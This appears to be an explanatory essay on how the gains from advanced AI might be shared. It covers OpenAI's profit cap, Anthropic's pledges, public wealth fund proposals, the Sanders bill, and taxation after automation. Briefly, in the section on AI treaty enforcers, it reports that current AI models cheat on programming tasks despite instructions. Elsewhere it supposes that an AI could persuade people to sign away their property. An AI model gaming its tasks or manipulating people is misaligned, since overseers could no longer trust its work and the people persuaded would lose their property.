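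The exchange helps the nonprofit if OpenAI is very successful, but costs it a great deal in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limits would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old arrangement, but would get $312 billion from a 26 percent stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, but would get $2.6 trillion from its stake, before counting any extra shares.

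New investors had made part of their funding for OpenAI conditional on the change. This is the competitive pressure that worried O'Keefe and colleagues. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead, but the public, which stood to benefit from the cap, had no direct say.

Another of OpenAI's advance promises was a clause in its agreement with Microsoft that excluded artificial general intelligence from the technology Microsoft could use. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two companies have since dropped it. A contract binds its parties only until they agree to change it, so an outsider relying on a promise needs the power to block changes.

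All seven founders of Anthropic have personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, which were worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market listing in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the size of the eventual gift will depend on the share price. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not yet decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

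These pledges are still not binding after the listing. The listing gave the founders a market in which to sell their shares, so keeping the promise now means giving up money they could spend. It also makes some of them easier to monitor, because American law requires directors and senior officers of public companies to report gifts and sales of their shares. Otherwise, only conscience and reputation hold the founders to their pledges. They could bind themselves by transferring the shares irrevocably to a charity.

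Anthropic has gone further, promising 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Faisal reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing. A founder who changes their mind cannot simply take those shares back, but the fund is an entity within the company and its beneficiaries are still unclear.

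Companies sometimes keep such promises. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charitable work, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that it followed through the next year. But 1 percent is a small test of whether a company will keep its promise. The OpenAI cap would have cost investors far more, and they had it removed before they lost any money to it.

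### Who would make a great power keep its word?

A deal between states would be harder to enforce than one between companies, which answer to courts. If the United States and China agreed to share 10,000 units equally and one of them then gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could double its holdings by breaking the agreement. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to a state that dominated all others.

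Forethought argues that a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. Whether it is depends on what happens to the side that keeps its word. If a collapse only returned both sides to the original gamble, they would lose nothing by trying. But suppose one side slows down as agreed, the other cheats, and the honest side ends up with 1 unit, which is worth 0 points. If the other side complies, the agreement is worth 3.7 points to the honest side. The gamble is worth 2 points, so the agreement is better only if the chance of compliance is above about 54 percent.

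Both sides can improve those chances by growing gradually and in proportion. If either grows too fast, the other retaliates while it still can. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, cares enough about future cooperation, and is safe from any single act of cheating. American and Soviet leaders relied on similar conditions when they limited their nuclear arsenals and used satellites and inspectors to check compliance. They also restricted missile defences, so that neither side could attack without fearing retaliation.

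Nuclear missiles need silos and submarines, which are hard to hide completely, but an AI breakthrough might be a better algorithm running in a data centre that looks like any other. If a country could build a decisive lead in secret, its rival might discover the cheating only when it could no longer retaliate.

The parties could commit to less by agreeing for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a possible review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign when nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But a power-sharing agreement with an expiry date gives both sides a reason to race for the stronger position before they renegotiate. If one side has pulled ahead by then, it will demand new terms, and the other will have lost most of its insurance against falling behind.

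AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each country could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations, including small ones, even if its leaders later lost their nerve. Each could also install a system that would damage the country's own capabilities if the country broke the agreement. Each side would still have to inspect the other's systems to verify that they worked as described.

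A more ambitious proposal is to give an AI system control of enough military force to enforce the treaty against both sides. Great powers have never trusted a common institution with that much force, though smaller states have sometimes come close, as when the American states created a federal government with its own army. Both sides might accept an AI enforcer where they would not accept a human one, if they could confirm that it would follow the agreed rules and that nobody could alter them.

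This would address the commitment problem that Powell describes, since a rising state could no longer break its promises once it grew stronger. It might not require machines much smarter than people. Negotiators would mainly need systems that both sides trusted with weapons, and terms that both preferred to the risk of losing everything.

Trust is the harder requirement. Engineers can inspect the billions of numbers that make up an AI model and still not know how it will behave. Two countries could train the enforcer together, but one might subtly sabotage the training, and any tool for detecting sabotage would also need checking. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* notes that current AI models cheat on programming tasks despite instructions to behave well. Another replies that training has rewarded them for that particular kind of cheating, which would make the fault more limited but still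 alarming in a system that controls an army.

Leaders may accept imperfect guarantees if the alternative is to fall hopelessly behind within months. Militaries will probably also have used AI for many lower-stakes tasks by then, which could make this step feel less drastic. But the rapid progress that makes an enforcer possible also shortens the time available to test it. A country that fears defeat next year may attack before the enforcer is finished.

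Distance would make enforcement harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a civilisation spread across many galaxies, where neighbours might take millions of years to learn of an invasion. Because punishment would come too late, the essay proposes AI surveillance on every spacecraft to prevent violations.

Closer ties could reduce the need for an enforcer. Members of the European Union merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought suggests that rival powers could likewise combine some of their functions or develop advanced AI together. They would have to start early, because Europe's integration took decades.

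### Whose interests would an early deal protect?

In Forethought's example, the two powers divide all 10,000 units between themselves. The deal could leave everyone else with nothing and still be a great success for both powers. An agreement between leaders might even exclude their own citizens, if the AI systems that enforced it were loyal to those leaders personally.

Forethought argues that two powers are better than a single ruler with no rivals. People could compare two systems of government, and those who disliked one might be able to move to the other. But a perfectly enforced settlement would end the powers' rivalry, and with it some of their reason to treat anyone else well. Outsiders would therefore need terms of their own in the agreement, such as a right to emigrate or a guaranteed share of resources, before the parties made it permanent.

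Individuals can also make early deals that they come to regret. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Someone who sold a claim on the future AI economy for a few months' rent could make the same mistake and have no wages later to help them recover.

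Forethought suggests several safeguards, including a test of whether people understand what they are giving up and a limit on the share of their future claim they can trade, perhaps 10 percent. A court, or an AI system that both parties trust, could also cancel agreements that were clearly foolish given what people knew when they made them. These measures would protect the poor better than they would restrain great powers, because great powers can ignore a court.

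### Would anyone still honour the claims?

A deal about future wealth is useful only if the eventual winners recognise the claims it creates. Forethought notes that ordinary contracts may fail even if the legal system survives. If governments auctioned rights to the resources of space, people could bet money they already have and bid with their winnings. American regulators once treated the idea of auctioning radio frequencies as a joke, but later auctions raised tens of billions of dollars. If a government instead gave every citizen a free share of space resources, most future wealth would come from something people do not yet own, and common law courts generally refuse to enforce the sale of income from a right that does not exist yet.

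*On owning galaxies* doubts that the legal system would survive in any useful sense. A company's board may have the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but that right would mean little if the chief executive controlled an AI more powerful than the police. The same applies to a windfall clause, a founder's pledge or a certificate for 5 percent of a company. Even an AI that formally respected property rights could persuade people to sign their property away.

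A benevolent AI might not preserve today's claims either. If it cared about everyone's interests, it would have little reason to reward people for having owned the right shares at the right time. *dos capital* finds a similar tension in arguments that assume property will stay secure far into the future but also call for heavy wealth taxes, which already limit what owners can keep.

Guive Assadi is more optimistic in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He presents property rights as a stable way to coordinate, because seizing one group's property gives every other owner a reason to fear being next. Owners who rely on the system therefore have a motive to defend all of it. *On owning galaxies* anticipates a version of this argument and replies that powerful AIs might respect one another's property without extending the same protection to people,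 much as countries recognise one another's borders but not the territory a dog marks.

Alexander argues that property could survive, though he considers other outcomes possible too. If AI turns out well, he expects it will probably follow rules much like those companies write for it today, including rules about obeying the law. He also expects the people in charge to be mostly rich, and thinks events may move too quickly for anyone to replace the existing economic order. On this view, old claims survive because influential people hold them too. A pension fund that owns the same class of shares as an AI company's directors would be fairly safe, since the directors could not easily cancel its shares without endangering their own. A promise that benefits only the public, such as a windfall clause, would lack this protection.

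## What have AI companies and governments offered each other?

Making the public a shareholder is one way to give it that protection. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies discussed doing this through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to the public budget. The proposals ranged from a voluntary gift of about 1 percent of a company's shares to a compulsory transfer of half.

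### From a policy paper to the White House

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, first suggested a public stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). President Trump was already interested in a national investment fund and ordered officials to plan one that February. In August 2025, his government took about 10 percent of Intel, a struggling chipmaker. Trump later told CNBC (2026) that he had said to the company, "I can solve your problem, but I want 10% of the company."

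OpenAI published its own proposal in April 2026, in a paper on industrial policy. Its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

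The paper leaves policymakers and companies to decide together how to finance the fund. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Altman had once suggested that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares every year. If a company paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own 7 percent of the company after three years, 22 percent after ten and half after about 28.

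On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, called for the public to own a 50 percent stake in AI companies straight away. Altman asked to see him that week, and they talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies, but could not support 50 percent. Sanders also objected to the industry's spending on elections. His spokesman said that Altman had not agreed to any of the senator's main points.

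On 5 June, Trump told reporters he was considering an arrangement that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He expected to discuss it with AI executives the following week. Later that month, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, the meeting had not taken place and two cabinet members preferred different designs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a national fund.

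People in the industry expected companies to donate 1 to 5 percent of their shares, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving 5 percent, and that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same proportion. A week later, Altman said that recent reports about the stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

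### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales. The tax would cover AI labs and firms that run data centres, supply computing infrastructure or make advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to separate the AI part within 90 days, so that the public would own half of that part only.

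The threshold would give small companies a reason to stay small. The owners of a company with $199 million in sales would keep all their shares, but they would lose half of them if sales reached $200 million. Growing past that point would benefit the owners only if it eventually made the company more than twice as valuable.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, according to its official summary, a seven-person commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

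In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Stanciuc notes that wording can affect such results. Some supporters might also change their minds if they expected the transfer to reduce the value of their pensions. Despite the public support, Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

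By early December 2026, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and no AI lab appeared to have given the government any shares. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, quotes an October interview in which Trump said of taking a stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Cameron also mentions a newspaper report that Altman had privately denied planning to give away 5 percent. Anthropic's public benefit fund does not give the government a stake. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

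### How much would each person get?

The table shows each proposed holding divided among 340 million Americans, assuming the fund pays out 4 percent of its value a year. For Anthropic, it uses the company's value after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, about $1.75 trillion. For OpenAI, it uses the $852 billion valuation from the company's March funding round, which *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, from Tom's Hardware, also uses. The last two rows use Sanders's estimate that half the equity of the companies his bill covers is worth $7 trillion.

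| Public holding | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of a $1.75 trillion company | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| 5% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

Altman was reportedly thinking of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds about $89 billion, slightly more than a 5 percent stake in a $1.75 trillion company would be worth. It can pay each person that much because fewer than a million people share the money.

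None of these sums would replace a wage, but the point of owning shares is to benefit if AI companies become much more valuable. If a $1.75 trillion company grew a hundredfold, the public's 5 percent would pay each American about $1,030 a year. Five percent of all the companies the Sanders bill covers would pay about $8,200 if they also grew a hundredfold. However, companies often issue new shares, which would shrink the public's percentage unless the agreement gave the fund a right to additional shares.

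### Who can refuse?

The companies can refuse to donate, and Anthropic apparently has. According to Tech Times, someone familiar with the matter said in June that the company was not discussing a stake with the administration. Relations between them were already poor after Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the Pentagon use it without certain safeguards.

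Anthropic does not object to public ownership in general. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic's suggestion of national wealth funds "with stakes in AI". Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes another Anthropic proposal, investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI might take. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a basic income funded by taxes on AI firms, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). A tax would apply to Anthropic's competitors too, whereas a company that donates alone gives up money that its rivals keep. Altman wants every lab to contribute the same share, which would solve this problem only if they all agreed.

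The administration and Congress can also refuse. Axios reports that a deal with the labs would probably need a new law. The government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which Congress had passed to support American chip factories.

The government's strongest leverage is its power to delay new models. When it banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had to disable both models for a short time. The restrictions ended in late June, after weeks of talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards. Under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that the company made these changes before releasing the models to the public on 9 July.

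In these cases, the two sides did reach a bargain. The companies changed their products or safeguards, and the government let them release their models. Anthropic got its models back, reportedly without discussing shares, so a stake in the company was evidently not a condition of release.

If the talks about shares fail, the companies keep their equity and the government keeps its power over releases. Both can accept that outcome, which may help explain why the talks have moved slowly. The public would get no shares, and it is not a party to the negotiations. Its leverage comes from elections and from the land, water and electricity that data centres need. Local opposition has led politicians in Ohio and Virginia to reconsider tax incentives they once offered data centres.

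Altman and Sanders were also negotiating over different things. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), Sanders said that having public representatives with half the votes mattered more than the $1,000 payment. Even if Altman offered far more than 5 percent, shares without votes would not give Sanders what he most wants.

### Are the companies buying protection?

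A company might gain by giving away 5 percent of its shares if it fears that a later Congress will take half. If the gift removed this danger completely, the owners would keep 95 percent for certain, which would leave them better off on average if the chance of losing half was above 10 percent. If the gift only halved the danger, the original chance would have to be above about 19 percent. The gift could be worthwhile at lower odds if it also helped the company release its models sooner.

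Today's government cannot bind the next one, which is a problem for the company. Even after the public owns 5 percent, a new Congress could take half of the rest. The company could hand over the shares in instalments and stop if the government treated it badly, but the public's income would then depend on the government continuing to please the company.

Several investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. One who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues that close ties to the government just before OpenAI's planned stock market listing would shield the company from future regulation. The timing supports the investors' suspicion, since the report of a 5 percent stake appeared while the White House was still deciding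 when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely.

OpenAI's stated reason is that ordinary people should benefit directly from AI's growth even if they cannot afford to invest. There is some evidence that it means this. Altman raised the idea more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so he cannot have invented it to settle that dispute. The general tax he suggested, at 2.5 percent a year, would also have cost OpenAI's owners far more than a single gift of 5 percent. But it would cost them nothing unless it was enacted.

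Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies also want insurance against Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. OpenAI had already asked the White House for public help in October 2025, in a letter that proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand data centres and the electricity grid. On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a federal backstop, meaning a promise to cover lenders' losses, could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure.

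The administration rejected the idea. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested* points out that this appears to contradict the letter. The letter shows that OpenAI wanted the government to support borrowing in its industry, but it is much weaker evidence about the later offer of shares, because Altman had first suggested a public stake months before the letter.

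Whatever the companies intend, a government stake could make a rescue more likely. If OpenAI failed, a government with 5 percent of it would lose $42.6 billion at the March valuation and would have to explain to voters what had happened to their shares. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget.

Public shares in AI companies could also protect the companies by making them more popular, much as the samurai's bonds helped Japan's new government. Voters who receive a yearly payment from the companies may be less willing to support rules that would reduce it.

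### Can a government regulate companies it partly owns?

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government with shares in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes him on the government's existing roles: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help that company grow.

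The larger the public's stake in a company, the more the public loses when a safety rule lowers the company's value. Suppose a rule would reduce a company's value by $100 billion and prevent $30 billion worth of harm to the public. If the public owns 5 percent of the company, it loses $5 billion on its shares and still gains from the rule. If it owns half, it loses $50 billion, and a government concerned only with the public's total wealth would drop the rule.

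If the $100 billion would simply disappear, the rule costs more than it saves, and the government with the larger stake arguably makes the better decision. But much of a company's value may come from a lack of competition. A rule that helped new firms enter the market could reduce the company's value by $100 billion while giving most of that money to its customers and competitors. A government that owned half the company would have a reason to oppose such a rule even if the country as a whole gained from it.

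The government already has a financial interest in these companies, since it takes 21 percent of their taxable profits. A 5 percent stake would add fairly little to that, but it would come with a share price that everyone can see and a president can take credit for. Trump told CNBC that the country had made $60 or $70 billion on Intel in eight months, and complained that he got no credit for it.

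Sanders wants to use the public's shareholder votes to make companies behave better. The law would require his commissioners to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability, but also the fund's "financial solvency", so they would face the same conflict. The government could reduce the conflict by holding shares without votes and leaving the rules to a separate agency, but that would give up the control that Sanders considers the main point of the bill.

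### Who would control the fund?

The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. These rules are meant to keep any one politician from controlling the votes of half the AI industry.

They may not be enough. In the CNBC interview, Joe Kernen noted that a recent Supreme Court ruling lets the president dismiss officials at federal agencies other than the Federal Reserve. If the ruling applied to the new commission, a president could remove members because of how they voted. The president, who already commands the army and the police, would then also have great influence over the most powerful AI systems, which is the kind of concentration of power the bill is supposed to prevent.

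Putting shares into individual accounts, as Bessent prefers, would avoid this. Each person would own their shares, and taking them back would anger millions of people. But small shareholders rarely act together, so the companies' present owners would probably keep control.

### Would the income be reliable?

Norway's oil fund spreads its money across thousands of companies worldwide. A fund that held only AI shares would be much riskier, and Zuckerman thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may not be worth the trillions that investors expect. Sanders's office replies that if the shares fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still be worth less. If AI shares lost half their value, a payment of about $1,030 would fall to about $515.

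The payment raises another problem even if the shares do well. Cameron points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits, so their shares usually pay about 0.5 percent in cash. At that rate, the fund would have to sell 4.5 percent of its shares every year to cover a 5 percent payout. Its holding would fall below half in the first year, and the other shareholders could then outvote it. After ten years it would own about 32 percent. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to control the companies or to pay for benefits, but cannot keep doing both.

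The fund could insist on larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest in new models. OpenAI's version avoids some of these difficulties because it would invest in a wide range of firms without needing to control any of them. It could reduce its risk by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, but it would then gain less if a few AI companies captured most of the growth.

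### What about people in other countries?

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies built their models on the collective knowledge of humanity. Most of humanity lives outside the United States and would receive nothing from his fund. If the $7 trillion belonged equally to everyone in the world, each person's share would be about $850, which would pay $34 a year at a 4 percent payout rate. OpenAI reports that a billion people use ChatGPT, but the public wealth fund in its paper is also for citizens.

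Other governments could create their own funds and buy shares in American AI companies, as Norway already buys shares abroad. This would work for countries with savings, but poorer countries would have to borrow or cut other spending, and most have no domestic AI companies to ask for a donation. They also have much less leverage than the American government, which can delay a model's release everywhere.

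In August, OpenAI announced grants for 14 independent projects, sharing $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), one of the recipients, the Windfall Trust, will set up an international group to study how countries could prepare together for AI's economic effects. The grants pay for research, and neither OpenAI nor the American government has offered people in other countries a share of the AI companies.

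## How does bargaining compare with taxing and redistributing?

A government can tax AI companies and their owners without their consent, but it needs the support of a majority of voters or legislators. It also needs officials who can find the wealth, value it and collect the tax, and the wealth has to stay where they can tax it. The best tax changes as automation advances, because a tax raises little money if what it taxes no longer earns much.

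### Which taxes would still work after full automation?

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a model where production requires physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking to direct it. People or AI software can do the thinking. Neither input is much use without the other, so most of the income goes to whichever is scarcer.

The model has three stages. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI takes over some essential tasks completely, while others still need people. In both stages, human thinking eventually limits growth, so workers keep a substantial share of income. Inequality rises at first and later falls back towards its earlier level. In the third stage, AI can do every essential task. Companies can copy the software onto all the hardware they have, which makes thinking plentiful and hardware scarce. The share of income going to owners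 of computers, robots and other physical capital then approaches 100 percent.

The share of income going to AI software itself approaches zero. A "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models named after the small pieces of text they process, would therefore raise a shrinking share of income at a fixed rate. Suppose software earns 10 percent of a national income of 1,000. A 20 percent token tax raises 20, or 2 percent of income. If the economy grows tenfold and software's share falls to 1 percent, the tax still raises 20, which is 0.2 percent of income.

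The table gives the model's results for the third stage. Each tax pays for a universal basic income, an equal and unconditional payment to everyone.

| Policy | Effect on inequality after full automation |
|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone gets a share of capital) | Reduces inequality of both ownership and income |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Reduces inequality of income only |
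| Permits to build computers and robots, sold by the state | Same as a capital tax, but harder to evade |
| Tax on land or energy | Similar to a capital tax, but weaker or less certain |
| Tax on consumption | Weaker than a capital tax |
| Token tax | Almost none |

Universal basic capital has the advantage that its payments grow with the capital stock. A legislature has to keep raising a basic income, and the owners who pay for it have a reason to lobby for smaller increases. If a basic income starts at 10 percent of average income and rises by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 15 percent, it will be worth less than 1 percent of average income after 20 years. But people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or they could lose it, as many Russians lost their vouchers.

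The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed the permit scheme. Governments would limit the total production of robots and computing power, auction the right to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Because companies would need to buy a permit before building, they would have less chance to hide the machines from the tax authorities.

Land cannot move abroad and electricity is easy to measure, so both are convenient to tax. But all natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, so a tax on them could not redistribute much until that share rose. A consumption tax could be useful during the transition because it does not discourage saving. It would fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for something other than human consumption, such as building more AI.

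Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out most details of how people and markets would respond, so their results show which policies reduce inequality but not how high a tax should be. They assume that owners keep saving enough to sustain growth and that AI remains under human control. They also point out that when a country uses foreign-owned AI, inequality among its own people may fall, but only because the profits go abroad and leave the country poorer.

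### Can a tax leave every group better off?

While people still build AI, some workers gain from it and others lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* divides workers into three groups. AI can replace workers such as customer service staff and coders who do routine work, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Doctors and teachers use AI but neither build it nor compete with it, and their wages rise in line with the economy. Machine learning engineers and others who build AI gain the most, because the AI industry and the rest of the economy compete to hire them.

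The simplest version of the model has equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders, and only the builders can produce AI. The table sets both groups' wages at 100 when firms first adopt AI and shows how they change as AI becomes more productive. The last two columns each give the tax on builders needed to meet a different goal.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax that gives both groups equal incomes |
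|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

Protecting the replaceable workers' old standard of living gets easier after a difficult period, because each of them can lose at most 100 while the builders' wages keep rising. Sharing the gains equally requires an ever higher tax as the gap between the two wages widens.

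Retraining does not narrow this wage gap during the transition. If more people learn to build AI, builders' wages fall, but AI also becomes cheaper, which lowers the wages of the workers it competes with. Each person who retrains still gets the higher builder's wage.

The tax is a Pareto improvement only compared with the time before AI. At a productivity of 4, builders take home 150 after the 25 percent tax, which is more than their original 100 but less than the 200 they would keep without it. In a negotiation, they would refuse the tax because their fallback would be 200. A majority can impose it anyway, as long as the builders do not emigrate or work less, and the model assumes that they do neither.

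Taxing AI companies' profits seems a more obvious way to compensate the losers than bargaining. In a competitive market there are no excess profits to tax, so the model also includes a case where a single company has a monopoly. The monopolist sells less AI at a higher price, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but leaves the economy smaller than it would be under competition.

Even then, a profit tax alone cannot cover the workers' losses at first. Profit is the margin on each sale multiplied by the number of sales, and both start close to zero. When AI has only a small advantage over workers, doubling that advantage roughly doubles both the margin and the sales, so profit grows about fourfold. The workers' losses only double, but they start much larger than the profit.

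At a productivity of 2, the model's formulas imply that the monopolist earns a profit of about 6 for each replaceable worker, and each of those workers loses 16. Even a tax that took nearly all the profit would leave about 10 of each worker's loss uncompensated. The government could raise the rest by taxing the builders, whose wages have risen by 19. Profit alone covers the loss only once productivity reaches about 5.9.

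The same reasoning applies to other scarce inputs. If chips, land or electricity limit the production of AI, their owners receive part of the gain, and the government can tax those owners too. Taxing them becomes more important as AI takes over the work of building AI, because few highly paid builders will be left to tax and the money will have to come from the owners of hardware, as it does in Growiec and colleagues' third stage.

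### Would inequality grow without limit?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that started a wide debate among economists around New Year 2026, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

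Capital has so far needed labour to be productive. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise. This has limited how much saving alone can increase inequality. But robots that can work without people remain useful however many there are. Their owners can keep reinvesting without pushing up wages, and eventually nearly all income goes to capital.

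If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, compared with a recorded maximum of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich have better investment opportunities. Small investors can rarely buy into private firms, whose share of corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

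Small differences in growth rates produce enormous differences in wealth over time. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 15 percent, the first family will own almost 99 percent of their combined wealth after a century. Today a family can recover from a bad investment or a spendthrift heir by working, but with transformative technology that would no longer be possible.

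Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop this. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

They accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on how much owners reinvested. If owners reinvest a 20 percent return and the government takes a quarter of it to pay for people's consumption, growth falls to 15 percent. After 20 years, the economy is less than half the size it would have been without the tax. People without capital would probably still prefer this to a larger economy that gave them nothing.

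Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the essay's two main claims: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a capital tax is then almost the only remedy. He found it hard to keep track of separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying a tax. Who ends up paying matters a lot while people still have jobs. If a tax on factories leads companies to build fewer of them, wages may fall, and workers will then bear part of the cost. Once machines do all the work, workers can't bear the cost this way because they earn no wages.

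Other critics object to the argument's assumptions. It assumes that machines will replace labour completely, but that people will still own the machines and control what they do. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them might end up with nearly everything. The argument also assumes that governments will protect private fortunes of any size for centuries without redistributing them. An inheritance tax also depends on rich people dying, which medicine might prevent. Trammell and Patel say that they are exploring what follows from a set of assumptions, but their conclusion is less useful for guiding policy the more of those assumptions one doubts.

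Ammann's argument that fast growth can make unequal shares tolerable applies here too, since the poorer of the two families becomes more than a million times richer over the century. But the argument applies only to people who start with some capital, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. It also does little to address the worry that the richest could use their money to control governments.

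### Can a government tax wealth that can leave?

Owners can move capital abroad much more easily than most workers can emigrate. They can let a factory wear out and build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or after no more than a year at a 100 percent return.

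Full automation would also remove the main reason for companies to stay in a country that taxes them. Companies today need skilled workers, who live in particular places, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere. Some could even operate in international waters or in space, where no government has clear authority to tax them.

Governments then have a reason to undercut one another. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital and tax it at 30 percent. If one cuts its rate to 20 percent and attracts 80 units from the other, its revenue rises from 30 to 36, while the other's falls to 6. If the second country matches the cut, the capital returns and each collects 20, less than the 30 each would have collected if both had kept the higher rate.

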